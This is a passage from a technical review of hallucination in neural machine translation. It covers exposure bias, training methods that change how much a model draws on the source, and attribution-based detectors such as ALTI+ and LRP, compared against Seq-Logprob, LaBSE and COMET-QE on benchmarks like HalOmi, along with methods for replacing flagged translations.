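Exposure bias could explain why a model relies on a bad prefix, because a model trained only on correct prefixes hasn't learned when to rely on them less. Wang and Sennrich tested this explanation on German–English models trained on medical text. They asked annotators to identify translations that were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. Such translations made up 1–2% of the output on medical text and 33–35% on text from four other domains (software, law, the Koran and film subtitles).

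One model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it." Given a line of the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth, it produced "Do not drive or use machines," a warning that might appear in a medicine leaflet.

Wang and Sennrich then trained the models further with minimum risk training. In this method, the model writes several candidate translations of a training sentence, and a loss Δ measures how far each candidate ỹ is from the reference y. Training reduces the expected loss, or risk:

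risk = sum over candidates of P(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a hallucination with a loss of 0.9, and 0.4 to a decent translation with a loss of 0.3. The risk, or expected loss, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If training swaps the two probabilities, the risk falls to 0.54. Wang and Sennrich used four candidates and a loss based on BLEU. Training the model on its own output, including its mistakes, removes the mismatch between training and use.

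After minimum risk training, the share of hallucinations on the unfamiliar domains fell from 35% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 26% in another trained with label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions. The first example became "We have found it." The second became "Do not apply to dleugner," which includes a mangled piece of the German word for "denier". Annotators no longer counted the second translation as a hallucination because it wasn't fluent. Some of the reduction therefore came from translations becoming less fluent, although Wang and Sennrich reasonably prefer a failed attempt at the source to a fluent sentence about something else.

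They also compared, step by step, the probabilities of two translations for each source sentence from an unfamiliar domain: the correct one and a distractor, which was a random medical sentence of the same length. The ordinary model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only at the first few steps. After that, the two had about the same probability per token, so a model that starts on the wrong sentence loses almost no probability by continuing with it. Minimum risk training widened the gap at the later steps. On medical text, the ordinary model had a much larger gap at the beginning, which would explain why it rarely started to hallucinate there.

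This also explains why a wider beam search unexpectedly produced more hallucinations. Beam search keeps several partial translations at once and finally chooses the most probable one. Keeping more of them lets more wrong beginnings survive the first few steps, and some of these later become more probable than the correct translation. In the model with label smoothing, the share of hallucinations rose from 27% with one partial translation to 33% with 4 and 39% with 50. After minimum risk training, the corresponding figures were 24%, 26% and 32%.

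Unfamiliar text may have less effect on models with broader training. Guerreiro and colleagues compared medical text with Wikipedia text in 18 translation directions and found that the M2M models didn't consistently hallucinate more on the medical text. They suggest that M2M's training data, more than 7 billion sentence pairs from the web, covers so many domains that medical text is hardly new to the models.

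### Training methods that change the source contribution

Wang and Sennrich suggested that minimum risk training works by increasing reliance on the source. Voita and colleagues measured that reliance with LRP in English–French models, and also tried word dropout, which replaces 10% of the tokens with random ones during training. Replacing target tokens gives the model some practice with faulty prefixes, while replacing source tokens shouldn't reduce exposure bias and so is a useful comparison.

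| Training method | Source contribution with the model's own prefixes | Source contribution with random prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk training | Higher | Higher, the highest of all |
| Word dropout in the target | Higher | Higher |
| Word dropout in the source | No noticeable change | Lower |

All the changes are relative to ordinary training. The pattern makes sense, since a model relies less on whichever input was unreliable during its training. It is also some support for LRP, because the measurements moved in the direction one would expect from the training methods.

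Minimum risk training was the only method that concentrated the source contribution on fewer tokens when the model continued its own text. Both kinds of word dropout spread it more widely. A higher source contribution therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies on fewer source tokens.

Voita and colleagues concluded that models with exposure bias are more prone to over-relying on the prefix, and therefore to hallucinating. Their experiments support the claim about reliance better than the claim about hallucination, because they didn't count hallucinations in these models. Wang and Sennrich did count hallucinations, but they used other languages and didn't measure source and prefix contributions. To show that greater use of the source reduces hallucinations, a study would need to measure both contributions and hallucinations in the same models.

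Minimum risk training also does more than remove exposure bias. A candidate translation that is a hallucination gets a high loss, so the model learns directly to make it less probable. This could reduce hallucinations even if exposure bias had nothing to do with them. Target-side word dropout would be a cleaner test because it changes the prefix without scoring whole translations, but Voita and colleagues don't report how it affects hallucination rates.

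Zhong and colleagues used scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the correct words in the training prefix with the model's own predictions. Their models then relied less on the prefix, and the share of hallucinated words fell from 31.3% to 30.9% with k = 1 and from 15.2% to 13.8% with k = 9. Hallucinated words that depended mainly on the prefix became less common, but those that depended mainly on the source became more common. This fits the idea that relying too much on the prefix causes some hallucinations, but it also suggests that pushing a model towards the source can produce errors of another kind.

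Exposure bias explains how a hallucination continues better than how it begins. When the first word of a translation is already wrong, no faulty prefix precedes it, so the cause has to lie in the source or in how the model processes it. Xu and colleagues triggered hallucinations by changing the source, for example by removing a few letters. According to LRP, the source contribution stayed above its usual level over the first 15 tokens, so there is no sign that the prefix became dominant later in those hallucinations either.

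## Detecting natural hallucinations by low source contribution

The experiments with disturbed prefixes and disturbed sources gave conflicting results on whether the source contribution falls when a model hallucinates. In a 2022 preprint, Dale and colleagues were the first to test this on hallucinations that a model had produced without any interference. They treated it as a detection problem. If hallucinations typically have a low source contribution, sorting translations by source contribution should put most hallucinations at the bottom.

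### The score and its main rival

For each token of a finished translation, ALTI+ gives a share to every source token. Dale and colleagues add up these shares to get the source contribution R_t(source), then average it over the T tokens of the translation:

score = (R_1(source) + … + R_T(source)) / T

A score below some threshold marks the translation as a likely hallucination. Calculating the score requires no human translation or second model, but it does require access to the internals of the model that produced the translation. Dale and colleagues chose ALTI+ over LRP because LRP takes more computation.

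The obvious rival was Seq-Logprob, the average log-probability that the model gave to its own tokens:

Seq-Logprob = (log P(y_1 | x) + … + log P(y_T | y_<T, x)) / T

If a model gave its two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the natural logarithms would be −0.69 and −1.39, and Seq-Logprob, their average, would be −1.04. A lower value means the model was less confident. The model already computes these probabilities when it translates, so the measure takes almost no extra computation. Guerreiro and colleagues had found that it detected hallucinations better than several methods designed to do so, including two based on attention.

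A model's confidence in its output differs from how much the source contributes to that output. The model can spread probability across three good synonyms while drawing heavily on the source, or assign high probability to a stock phrase that has nothing to do with the source.

### 3,415 suspicious translations

Dale and colleagues used the data that Guerreiro and colleagues collected in 2022. The model was a standard Transformer trained on two thirds of 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs from the 2018 WMT news translation data. It translated the remaining third, about 1.8 million sentences by Dale and colleagues' count. Guerreiro and colleagues removed noisy pairs, which left about 1.3 million.

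Hallucinations are so rare in such text that annotating a random sample would have been wasteful, so Guerreiro and colleagues ran ten detection methods over the translations. They took the 250 translations with the worst scores for each method, and another 250 at random from roughly the worst 0.4%. Professional translators annotated the resulting 3,415 translations. Even among these, 2,048 (60%) were correct.

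The two papers count the incorrect translations differently. Guerreiro and colleagues report 294 hallucinations (118 fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory) and 1,073 less serious errors. Dale and colleagues report 323 hallucinations and 1,044 errors. Both report the same number of correct translations, so 29 translations seem to have moved from errors to hallucinations. By the larger count, hallucinations make up 9.5% of the set.

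How the set was built affects the comparison between detectors. The ten methods used to choose the translations included Seq-Logprob but not ALTI+. The set therefore contains many correct translations chosen because Seq-Logprob gave them bad scores, but none chosen for their low source contribution. This probably makes Seq-Logprob's false alarms look more common than ALTI+'s. But the set may also lack hallucinations that only ALTI+ would have found, which would hide one of its possible strengths.

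### Fully detached hallucinations and the rest

Dale and colleagues report two measures. ROC AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as worse than a random translation that isn't one, so guessing gives 50%. Precision at 90% recall is more practical. It is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set so that the detector catches 90% of the hallucinations.

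They also tested detectors that use other models. LaBSE converts sentences in many languages into vectors, and the detector measures how similar the source and translation vectors are. The XNLI detector uses a model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another, and applies it in both directions. COMET-QE is a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation. COMET does the same but also requires a human translation, so it could not be used on new text.

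| Detector | Fully detached: AUC | Precision at 90% recall | All hallucinations: AUC | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ | 98.7 | 67.4 | 84.9 | 12.5 |
| Seq-Logprob | 93.5 | 31.0 | 83.0 | 13.9 |
| LaBSE | 98.5 | 70.3 | 91.7 | 25.9 |
| XNLI | 98.7 | 60.4 | 90.9 | 24.1 |
| COMET-QE | 66.1 | 6.0 | 70.2 | 14.2 |
| COMET | 87.7 | 12.6 | 83.4 | 19.2 |

The version Dale and colleagues published in July 2023 has the same figures.

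ALTI+ is excellent at detecting fully detached hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues counted 118 of these, so catching 90% means catching about 106. To do this, ALTI+ would flag about 158 translations, LaBSE about 151 and Seq-Logprob about 343. ALTI+ therefore performs about as well as LaBSE, a separate model trained to match sentences with their translations. ALTI+ also did much better than COMET, even though COMET had a human translation to compare with.

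This is the best evidence so far that the two senses of "detached" coincide. The translations that annotators called fully detached were the ones in which the decoder had drawn least on the encoder. It is also evidence that Xu and colleagues' result, a slightly higher source contribution after misspellings, does not hold for all hallucinations.

Source contribution may do better than Seq-Logprob partly because many fully detached hallucinations are stock sentences. Guerreiro and colleagues found only 44 different translations among the fully detached ones. Four were exact copies of training sentences, and the others contained long stretches that were frequent in the training data. A model can give high probabilities to the later words of "The staff were very friendly and helpful" whatever the German means, which would raise Seq-Logprob without raising the source contribution. The test is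 also less varied than its 118 cases suggest, because the same sentences recur as translations of different sources.

When all kinds of hallucination are counted together, ALTI+ is hardly usable at 90% recall. Its precision is 12.5%, little above the 9.5% expected from random flagging. To catch about 291 of the 323 hallucinations, ALTI+ would have to flag about 2,330 of the 3,415 translations, compared with about 3,070 for random flagging and 1,120 for LaBSE.

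Yet ALTI+ has a slightly higher AUC than Seq-Logprob on the same task. The two measures give different results because AUC reflects the whole ranking, while precision at 90% recall depends heavily on the hallucinations that are hardest to detect. ALTI+ ranks the worst hallucinations very near the bottom but places others among the correct translations.

### Partial hallucinations and the average

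Dale and colleagues explain this by the averaging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tokens which follow the source have a source contribution of 0.6 and detached tokens have 0.3. A fully detached translation scores 0.3. If 15 of 20 tokens follow the source and 5 are detached, the average is

(15 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3) / 20 = 0.525

If correct translations from the same model score between 0.5 and 0.65, this translation's score looks normal, even though a quarter of it is invented. The score would fall below 0.5 only if at least 7 of the 20 tokens were detached.

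Averaging over a shorter stretch would reduce the dilution. In the example, the lowest-scoring run of five tokens averages 0.3, which stands out clearly. But word endings, particles and closing punctuation have low source contributions in good translations too, so a detector that looked for the lowest stretch would raise more false alarms. Seq-Logprob is also an average, so it dilutes partial hallucinations in the same way.

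The scores of strongly detached hallucinations have two peaks under both methods. One group scores like fully detached hallucinations and the other like ordinary errors, which score much like correct translations. Dale and colleagues suggest that the two groups might differ in how detached the model was, or only in the proportion of hallucinated tokens, but they don't determine which.

Dilution alone would produce two peaks only if the proportions formed two clusters, for example a group with one invented phrase and a group with a few correct words. If they were spread evenly between a quarter and three quarters, the scores should form one broad hump. If the proportions do not cluster, there may be two kinds of partial hallucination, one where the decoder draws little on the source throughout and another where it draws on the source but still writes something unsupported. Counting the hallucinated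 words in each translation and plotting the count against the score would help decide between these explanations.

Ordinary errors score like correct translations, as expected from the definition of hallucination, so a normal source contribution does not show that a translation is good.

### Precision when hallucinations are rare

The precision figures come from a set in which hallucinations are far more common than in ordinary output. Guerreiro and colleagues cite earlier estimates of hallucination rates of 0.2% to 2% for text from the training domain, and expected their own model's rate to be near the lower end. Those estimates cover all kinds of hallucination, so the rate of fully detached ones should be lower.

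If h is the share of translations that are hallucinations, and f is the share of the other translations that the detector wrongly flags, then at 90% recall

precision = 0.9 × h / (0.9 × h + f × (1 − h))

With 118 fully detached hallucinations, the test results imply that f is about 1.6% for ALTI+, 7.2% for Seq-Logprob and 1.4% for LaBSE. Keeping f fixed and changing h gives the following precision.

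| Share of fully detached hallucinations | ALTI+ | Seq-Logprob | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (the test set) | 67% | 31% | 70% |
| 2% | 54% | 20% | 57% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 0.02% | 1.1% | 0.25% | 1.3% |

In a million translations with 200 fully detached hallucinations, ALTI+ would catch 180 and wrongly flag about 15,600 others.

These figures are rough. Dale and colleagues may have counted more than 118 fully detached cases, since they later report drawing 150 of them for another experiment. With 150 cases, the precision of ALTI+ would fall from 10% to 8%. A bigger uncertainty is whether f stays the same outside the test set. The correct translations in that set were included because some method flagged them as odd, so ordinary translations might cause fewer false alarms. If f were ten times smaller, the precision of ALTI+ at a rate of 0.2% would be 54% instead of 10%. Finding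 out which figure is closer would require running the detector on a large random sample and checking what it flags.

No plausible correction would help much when all hallucinations are taken together. At 90% recall, the implied f for ALTI+ is 66%, so it would flag about two thirds of the translations that contain no hallucination.

Whether low precision matters depends on what happens to the flagged translations. If a person has to read each one, a precision of 1% is hard to justify outside medicine or law. If the system translates the sentence again automatically, a false alarm only adds a little processing, provided that the second attempt doesn't replace a good translation with a worse one.

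### Eighteen translation directions

All of these results come from one model, one language pair and one kind of text. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, tested whether they hold more widely. They used the smallest version (600 million parameters) of NLLB-200, Meta's multilingual translation model. The data cover 18 translation directions. Sixteen are between English and eight other languages: Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish, which have plenty of training data, and Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, which have little. The other two are between Spanish and Yoruba, a pair the model had never seen together in training.

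The translations came from a multilingual test set and, for the larger languages, from comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Some were sampled at random, some were sampled with more weight on suspicious cases, and some were those that a group of detectors rated worst. Professional translators marked the hallucinated words and graded each translation. The mildest grade of hallucination covered one or two words, and a full hallucination covered everything except perhaps a word or two. After unusable translations were removed, 144 to 197 remained for each translation direction.

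Because there are several grades, a detector's score is the percentage of pairs of differently graded translations that it puts in the right order. With only two grades, this would be the ordinary AUC.

Dale and colleagues conclude that Seq-Logprob is the most stable internal detector of hallucinations. It averaged 79 over the 18 directions, compared with 74 for ALTI+. A third method, based on abnormal attention patterns, was close to chance at 53.

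Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2024) ran the same detectors on the same data and published the scores for each translation direction in *OTTAWA*. The table below gives the average scores. BLASER-QE, in the last column, predicts translation quality from multilingual sentence vectors.

| Directions | ALTI+ | Seq-Logprob | LaBSE | BLASER-QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with much training data | 78 | 88 | 89 | 89 |
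| Six with little training data | 71 | 70 | 66 | 79 |
| Spanish–Yoruba, both ways | 66 | 60 | 61 | 63 |

Seq-Logprob's lead over ALTI+ comes entirely from the well-resourced languages, where it scored higher in nine of the ten directions. ALTI+ scored higher in five of the other eight. "Most stable" fairly describes the overall average, but Seq-Logprob dropped 18 points from the first row to the second, while ALTI+ dropped only 7.

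The scores for single directions vary widely. ALTI+ scored 97 for English–German but 36 for English–Russian, where Seq-Logprob scored 95. A score below 50 means that hallucinations tended to have a higher source contribution than better translations. These scores may be based on only a few hallucinations. At least 3% of the translations in every direction were hallucinations, and the well-resourced directions out of English had fewer than those into English. With about 146 translations, 3% would be four or five. If a direction has five hallucinations, moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUC by 20 points. English–Russian also accounts for more than half of the gap between ALTI+ and Seq-Logprob in the first row. Without it, the averages are about 83 for ALTI+ and 88 for Seq-Logprob.

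Dale and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier results to the earlier work's use of a single language pair. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking also reverses within German–English. ALTI+ had an AUC of 84.9 and Seq-Logprob 83.0 on the 2022 data, but they scored 80 and 90 on the German–English part of HalOmi. The model and the text differ between the two datasets, and HalOmi counts hallucinations of one or two words, which averaging over the whole translation dilutes most. Selection may also have contributed, because ALTI+ was one of the detectors used to choose the translations in HalOmi, so its false alarms were as likely to be included as Seq-Logprob's.

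Most external detectors did badly on languages with little training data. XNLI fell to about chance, and LaBSE scored 57 for Kashmiri–English and 56 for Manipuri–English. Dale and colleagues attribute this to the models having seen too little of these languages. A detector that uses only the translation model's own calculations has this problem only to the extent that the translation model does.

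BLASER-QE is the exception, and it led in five of the six low-resource directions. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers tuned it on about 123,000 translations that people had rated for quality, from 24 systems in 62 language pairs. Its results therefore show what a detector can do with broad language coverage and many human judgements, whereas ALTI+ reached 71 without either.

HalOmi evaluates detectors on each translation direction separately, so it doesn't test whether one threshold works for all of them. A detector gets a perfect score for English–Yoruba if it ranks those translations correctly, whatever the absolute values of its scores. But the source contribution in M2M was much lower for translation into Zulu and Xhosa than for translation into English. If NLLB-200 behaves similarly, a single threshold might flag most translations into Yoruba and none into Spanish. Anyone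 using source contribution to detect hallucinations in a multilingual model would probably need to set a threshold for each direction. Setting one for 90% recall requires a collection of known hallucinations, which low-resource languages lack.

### Hallucinations from a weakened model

The HalOmi study also tested whether findings from provoked hallucinations hold for natural ones. Dale and colleagues multiplied the output of every cross-attention block in NLLB-200 by 0.3, which weakens the connection to the source but still lets the decoder write fluent text. They had the new translations annotated in the same way and ran the detectors again.

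| Detector | Natural translations | Translations from the weakened model |
|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 79 | 72 |
| ALTI+ | 74 | 83 |
| LaBSE | 78 | 82 |

ALTI+ was clearly worse than Seq-Logprob on natural translations but clearly better on the weakened model's translations. The weakened model hallucinated more often, so the mix of cases was different, but the reversal remained when Dale and colleagues matched the two sets for type of error, text and translation direction. On the matched sets, Seq-Logprob scored 81 and ALTI+ 77 for natural translations, while Seq-Logprob scored 76 and ALTI+ 83 for the weakened model's translations.

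This is not very surprising for ALTI+. Weakening cross-attention causes hallucinations by reducing the source information that reaches the decoder, which is the route ALTI+ measures. The multiplier was the same for every translation, so it can't by itself separate the hallucinations from the rest. But the translations that failed were presumably those that received the least source information, and these would have the lowest scores. Natural hallucinations can also arise in other ways.

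The same caution applies to the experiments with disturbed prefixes, which also push the model towards depending on the prefix. A low source contribution in such cases is weak evidence of how often a model fails this way without such interference.

### Replacing flagged translations

Detection is useful mainly if something better can take the place of the flagged translation. Guerreiro and colleagues proposed a procedure they call DeHallucinator, which has three steps:

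1. A detector flags a translation.
2. The same model translates the sentence ten more times with dropout switched on. Dropout disables a random part of the network. Developers normally use it only in training, and leaving it on gives a slightly different model, and often a different translation, on every run.
3. A scoring method picks the best of the new translations.

They applied this to 200 translations flagged by Seq-Logprob, using COMET-QE to choose among the candidates. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell to about a third of its earlier level. Almost all the translations that had been correct remained correct, so false alarms did little harm.

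Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that most hallucinations come from "bad luck" during generation rather than a deep defect, because a small random change to the network often avoids them. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair. This fits the idea that they stem from frequent phrases in the training data, which a slightly different version of the same network has also learned.

Dale and colleagues then tested whether they could use ALTI+ to choose among candidate translations by taking the one with the highest average source contribution. First they compared ways of generating candidates, including ordinary beam search, random sampling and versions of beam search designed to vary the results. Beam search with dropout worked best. Quality was still rising at ten candidates, so generating more would probably help when accuracy matters more than computing time.

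For the main comparison, three annotators judged translations of 200 sentences without knowing which method had produced each translation. The original translations of a little over half of these sentences were hallucinations.

| Translation chosen by | Hallucinations | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 53% | 20% |
| ALTI+ | 22% | 49% |
| COMET-QE | 22% | 54% |
| LaBSE | 16% | 56% |

ALTI+ removed as many hallucinations as COMET-QE, and LaBSE removed somewhat more than either, a statistically significant difference. LaBSE also yielded significantly more correct translations than ALTI+, but the gap between COMET-QE and ALTI+ could be due to chance. Agreement between the annotators was moderate, and Dale and colleagues counted tied votes as hallucinations.

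Dale and colleagues got 54% with COMET-QE, while Guerreiro and colleagues got 85% with the same method for generating and choosing candidates, but their samples differed. Dale and colleagues started with fewer correct translations and, by design, many hallucinations of the kind that the best detectors find, which are also the hardest to repair. Different annotators and guidelines may also explain some of the gap.

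COMET-QE detected fully detached hallucinations with a precision of only 6%, yet it was as good as ALTI+ at replacing hallucinations. Detection requires comparing translations of different sentences, so scores must be comparable between, say, a short headline and a long legal clause, whereas choosing a replacement only requires comparing translations of the same sentence. This should help ALTI+ too, because differences between languages, models and kinds of text don't affect that comparison.

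In an automatic evaluation with COMET on 600 sentences, choosing translations by ALTI+ raised the average score for fully detached hallucinations from −1.23 to −0.17, slightly more than COMET-QE did (−0.21). But for translations that were already correct, ALTI+ lowered the average from 0.27 to 0.25, while LaBSE raised it to 0.39. Among several decent translations, the one with the highest source contribution is not especially likely to be the best, and may just be the most literal. It therefore seems sensible to use ALTI+ to rule out detached candidates and another method to choose among the rest. Dale and colleagues didn't test such a combination, and they left the comparison of different pairs of detector and chooser to future work.

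Drawing all the candidates from one model is also a limitation. In their later study of large multilingual models, Guerreiro and colleagues found that switching to a bigger model trained on the same data rarely removed a hallucination. Switching to a model trained on different data, or in a different way, improved translation quality and nearly eliminated some kinds of failure.

Another option is to change the model so that it hallucinates less. Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) did this by using attribution methods to design a new training loss. If source contribution is used both as a training target and for detection, a model can learn to raise it without translating any better, for example by copying, and a low score would then no longer be a reliable warning. Minimum risk training is less exposed to this problem because it raised source contribution without having it as a target.

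### Newer detectors

Since 2023, some researchers have looked for better ways to use attribution. Xu and colleagues trained a small detector on patterns in token contributions, instead of relying on the total source contribution, and report that it outperformed quality estimation models on English–Chinese and German–English.

Other detectors look only at the source and the translation, so they can also be applied to commercial systems whose internal workings are hidden. Huang and colleagues' OTTAWA matches the words of a translation with words of the source and counts those left unmatched. Ordinary alignment tools tend to find a match for every word, because their designers assumed that the translation was correct. OTTAWA adds an empty word to the source, places it at a moderate distance from all the words of the translation, and lets any number of them match it. On HalOmi it averaged 79,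 the same as Seq-Logprob and slightly above ALTI+'s 75 in the same comparison. It was the best method for well-resourced languages, at 91, but scored 67 for languages with little data, where it relies on LaBSE, which represents them poorly.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, trained a detector for translation from Sinhala into English, a pair that HalOmi doesn't cover. They corrupted English translations from a cleaned set of Sinhala–English sentence pairs, for instance by swapping names, changing numbers, replacing a word with its opposite or having a translation model reword the English with a high degree of randomness. They then trained a multilingual language model to mark the altered words. On a test set in which half the translations were corrupted, the detector had an AUC of 97, compared with 88 for both log-probability and LaBSE.

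They also tested whether the detector uses the source, since corrupted English might look odd on its own. When they removed the Sinhala sentence or replaced it with another, the AUC fell to about 50. A version trained without any Sinhala still reached 85, so some corruptions can be detected from the English alone, but the full detector also uses the Sinhala.

The study mentions ALTI+ but doesn't test it. A fair comparison would be hard with these data because no model made the errors while translating the Sinhala source. Some came from programs that edited the English, and others from a version of NLLB-200 that reworded it. ALTI+ could be calculated by feeding the finished text through a translation model, but it would then describe how the model processes a prefix it was given, not how a model produces a hallucination.

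Obeysekara and Jayatilleke still give a reason to use a measure like ALTI+. They point out that a model that handles the source language poorly but English well can produce a confident English sentence while largely ignoring the source, and log-probability will miss it. They ran their detector on eight translation systems, and it flagged between 51 and 433 of 1,485 translations, depending on the system. In the strongest systems, its warnings were only weakly related to log-probability. Either confident hallucinations or false alarms could explain this, and the two can't be told apart without human annotations of those translations.

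Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's detector has the same problem as the older ones when hallucinations are rare. At the threshold they chose, it wrongly flags about 5% of the faithful translations in the test set. If only 0.2% of translations were hallucinated, fewer than 4 in 100 warnings would be correct. They also warn that thresholds set on balanced data flag too much output in real use.

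## Patterns within the source, single words and omissions

The source contribution can be the same whether the decoder moves through a German sentence or draws on its first word throughout. Xu and colleagues looked for signs of hallucination in how LRP divides the source contribution among the tokens. They tested whether a hallucinating model draws on only a few source tokens and whether it keeps drawing on the same ones, two ideas from earlier observations of attention.

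### Concentration and staticity

In this invented example, two translations of a three-token source each have four steps. The source contribution is 0.6 at every step in both translations.

| Step | Faithful translation (tokens 1, 2, 3) | Hallucination (tokens 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0.6 | 0.4, 0, 0.2 |

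To measure concentration, Xu and colleagues take each token's fraction of the source contribution at every step, average it over the steps and multiply by the number of source tokens, S. A token with an average contribution then scores 1. The three tokens score 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0 in the faithful translation, and 2.25, 0.5 and 0.25 in the hallucination. The high-contribution ratio is the fraction of source tokens that score above a threshold λ:

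r(λ) = (number of source tokens that score above λ) / S

With a threshold of 0.8, the ratio is 2/3 for the faithful translation and 1/3 for the hallucination.

Staticity measures how little the contributions change as the translation proceeds. Xu and colleagues cut the translation into windows of k tokens, average the contributions in each window, and calculate the cosine similarity of neighbouring windows. For two lists of contributions a and b, this is

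cos(a, b) = (a_1 × b_1 + … + a_S × b_S) / (length of a × length of b)

The similarity equals 1 when both windows divide the source contribution in the same proportions, and 0 when they draw on entirely different tokens. With k = 2, the averages in the faithful translation are (0.5, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4), which gives a similarity of 0.28. In the hallucination they are (0.5, 0.1, 0) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.1), which gives 0.97. A longer translation has more pairs of neighbouring windows, and staticity is the average similarity across those pairs.

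The window size matters when the output repeats itself. If a translation alternates between two words, the contributions may alternate too, so windows of one token look different while windows of two look the same. Xu and colleagues took the highest value across window sizes from 1 to 3.

They compared both measures between the English–Chinese hallucinations they had provoked by disturbing the source and the translations of the original sentences. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means a higher value in the hallucinations.

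| | Ratio, repetitive output | Ratio, other output | Staticity, repetitive output | Staticity, other output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | −1.05 | −1.13 | +3.16 | +2.16 |
| Attention weights | −1.03 | +0.51 | +1.92 | −1.10 |

According to LRP, hallucinations draw on fewer source tokens, and the pattern of source contributions changes much less from one output token to the next. Repetition can't fully explain the difference, because it is also large for output that doesn't repeat itself. For that output, attention weights show the opposite difference. The differences in the ratio of source tokens used are probably somewhat inflated, since Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that made them largest.

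### A classifier for natural hallucinations

Xu and colleagues then trained a small neural network, with fewer than 400 parameters, to recognise these patterns. Its inputs are the normalised contributions of the first few and last few source tokens, and the staticity for several window sizes. The inputs do not include the total source contribution, and halving every source token's contribution would leave them all unchanged. They trained the network on about 1,000 translations, roughly half of them hallucinations caused by disturbing the source sentences.

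The test translations came from unaltered sentences on unfamiliar subjects, taken from TED talks for English–Chinese and European Union legislation for German–English. For each language pair, Xu and colleagues chose about 300 translations that scored badly on automatic measures and 50 at random. Three bilingual annotators per pair looked for detached hallucinations, in which large segments of the translation are unrelated to the source. They found 111 among 408 English–Chinese translations and 189 among 423 German–English ones.

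| Detector | German–English AUC | English–Chinese AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LRP classifier | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| LRP classifier without staticity | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| LRP classifier without normalised contributions | 92.7 | 96.1 |
| Same inputs from attention weights | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| LASER | 89.5 | 75.3 |
| XLM-R | 45.6 | 93.3 |
| COMET-QE | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Model's own probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |

LASER, like LaBSE, compares sentence vectors. XLM-R is a multilingual language model that Xu and colleagues trained further on about 300,000 artificial examples. It did well on the talks but fell below chance on the legislation, which was less like its training text.

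The classifier depends mostly on staticity. Removing it lowers the AUC by 15 to 17 points, while removing the normalised contributions hardly changes the AUC. At its standard threshold, the full classifier found 76% of the German–English hallucinations and 86% of the English–Chinese ones, and about 87% of its warnings were correct for both language pairs.

Xu and colleagues didn't use the total source contribution as a detector on these test sets. They had found the total slightly higher in provoked hallucinations, but Dale and colleagues' German–English results suggest that natural ones may differ. The classifier's results therefore show that the pattern within the source is informative, but they don't rule out that the total is too.

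The model's own probability scored below 50, which is surprisingly low given that Seq-Logprob reached 93.5 for fully detached hallucinations in Dale and colleagues' German–English data. Xu and colleagues report that faithful translations with rare words often had low probabilities, while hallucinations made of frequent words could have high ones. Legislation contains many rare words, which may explain the low score.

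The classifier most often raised false alarms on incomprehensible translations whose phrases could still be matched to the source, and next most often on incomplete translations. It also missed some hallucinations, including one in which a German clause about goods shipped in the condition in which they were sent for exhibition became "THAT THE WOULD BE CONSIDERED IN THE COMMUNITY, IN which YOU WILL BE EXCLUSIVE". Xu and colleagues attribute such cases to the model mistranslating a long stretch of rare or unseen tokens. The decoder presumably still moves through the source as it does so, which would keep the pattern from looking static.

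Xu and colleagues also tried the detectors on 10,000 English news sentences, where hallucinations should be rare. They read the 20 Chinese translations that each detector rated most suspicious. Nine of the 20 were hallucinations for both the LRP classifier and XLM-R, and seven for LASER. They then set each detector to flag 1% of the translations, or 100, and looked only at those that two detectors both flagged. Precision was 89% for LRP with LASER and 83% for LRP with XLM-R, which is consistent with 8 hallucinations among 9 translations and 10 among 12.

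This is encouraging at a realistic rate of hallucinations, but the numbers are tiny. Nobody read the other translations, so the share of hallucinations the detectors missed is unknown.

### Attention and optimal transport

Attention weights need far less computation than LRP. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, used them to look for unusual translations without specifying which pattern should count as suspicious. They averaged the cross-attention weights of the last decoder layer over all heads and translation steps. This gives each source token one number, π_i, and the numbers add up to 1.

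Optimal transport measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another by moving parts of it around. The simplest detector, Wass-to-Unif, compares the attention with an even division among the S source tokens. Every move costs the same, so the score is

Wass-to-Unif = ½ × sum over i of |π_i − 1/S|

If four tokens receive 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of the attention, the score is 0.45, because 0.45 of the attention would have to move for each token to receive 0.25.

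This score also reflects staticity, because it is computed after averaging over steps. Suppose the decoder gives all its attention to one token at each step. If it attends to each of the four tokens once, the average is even and the score is 0. If it attends to the same token at every step, the score is 0.75.

Wass-to-Data instead compares the attention with that of good translations of similar length. The distance between two attention patterns is larger when attention has to move further along the sentence to turn one into the other. The score is the average distance to the few most similar examples. Wass-Combo uses the Wass-to-Unif score when it is extreme and the Wass-to-Data score otherwise.

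Guerreiro and colleagues tested these detectors on the 3,415 annotated German–English translations. They report that their method beat all earlier detectors based on the translation model itself and was competitive with detectors that use large external models.

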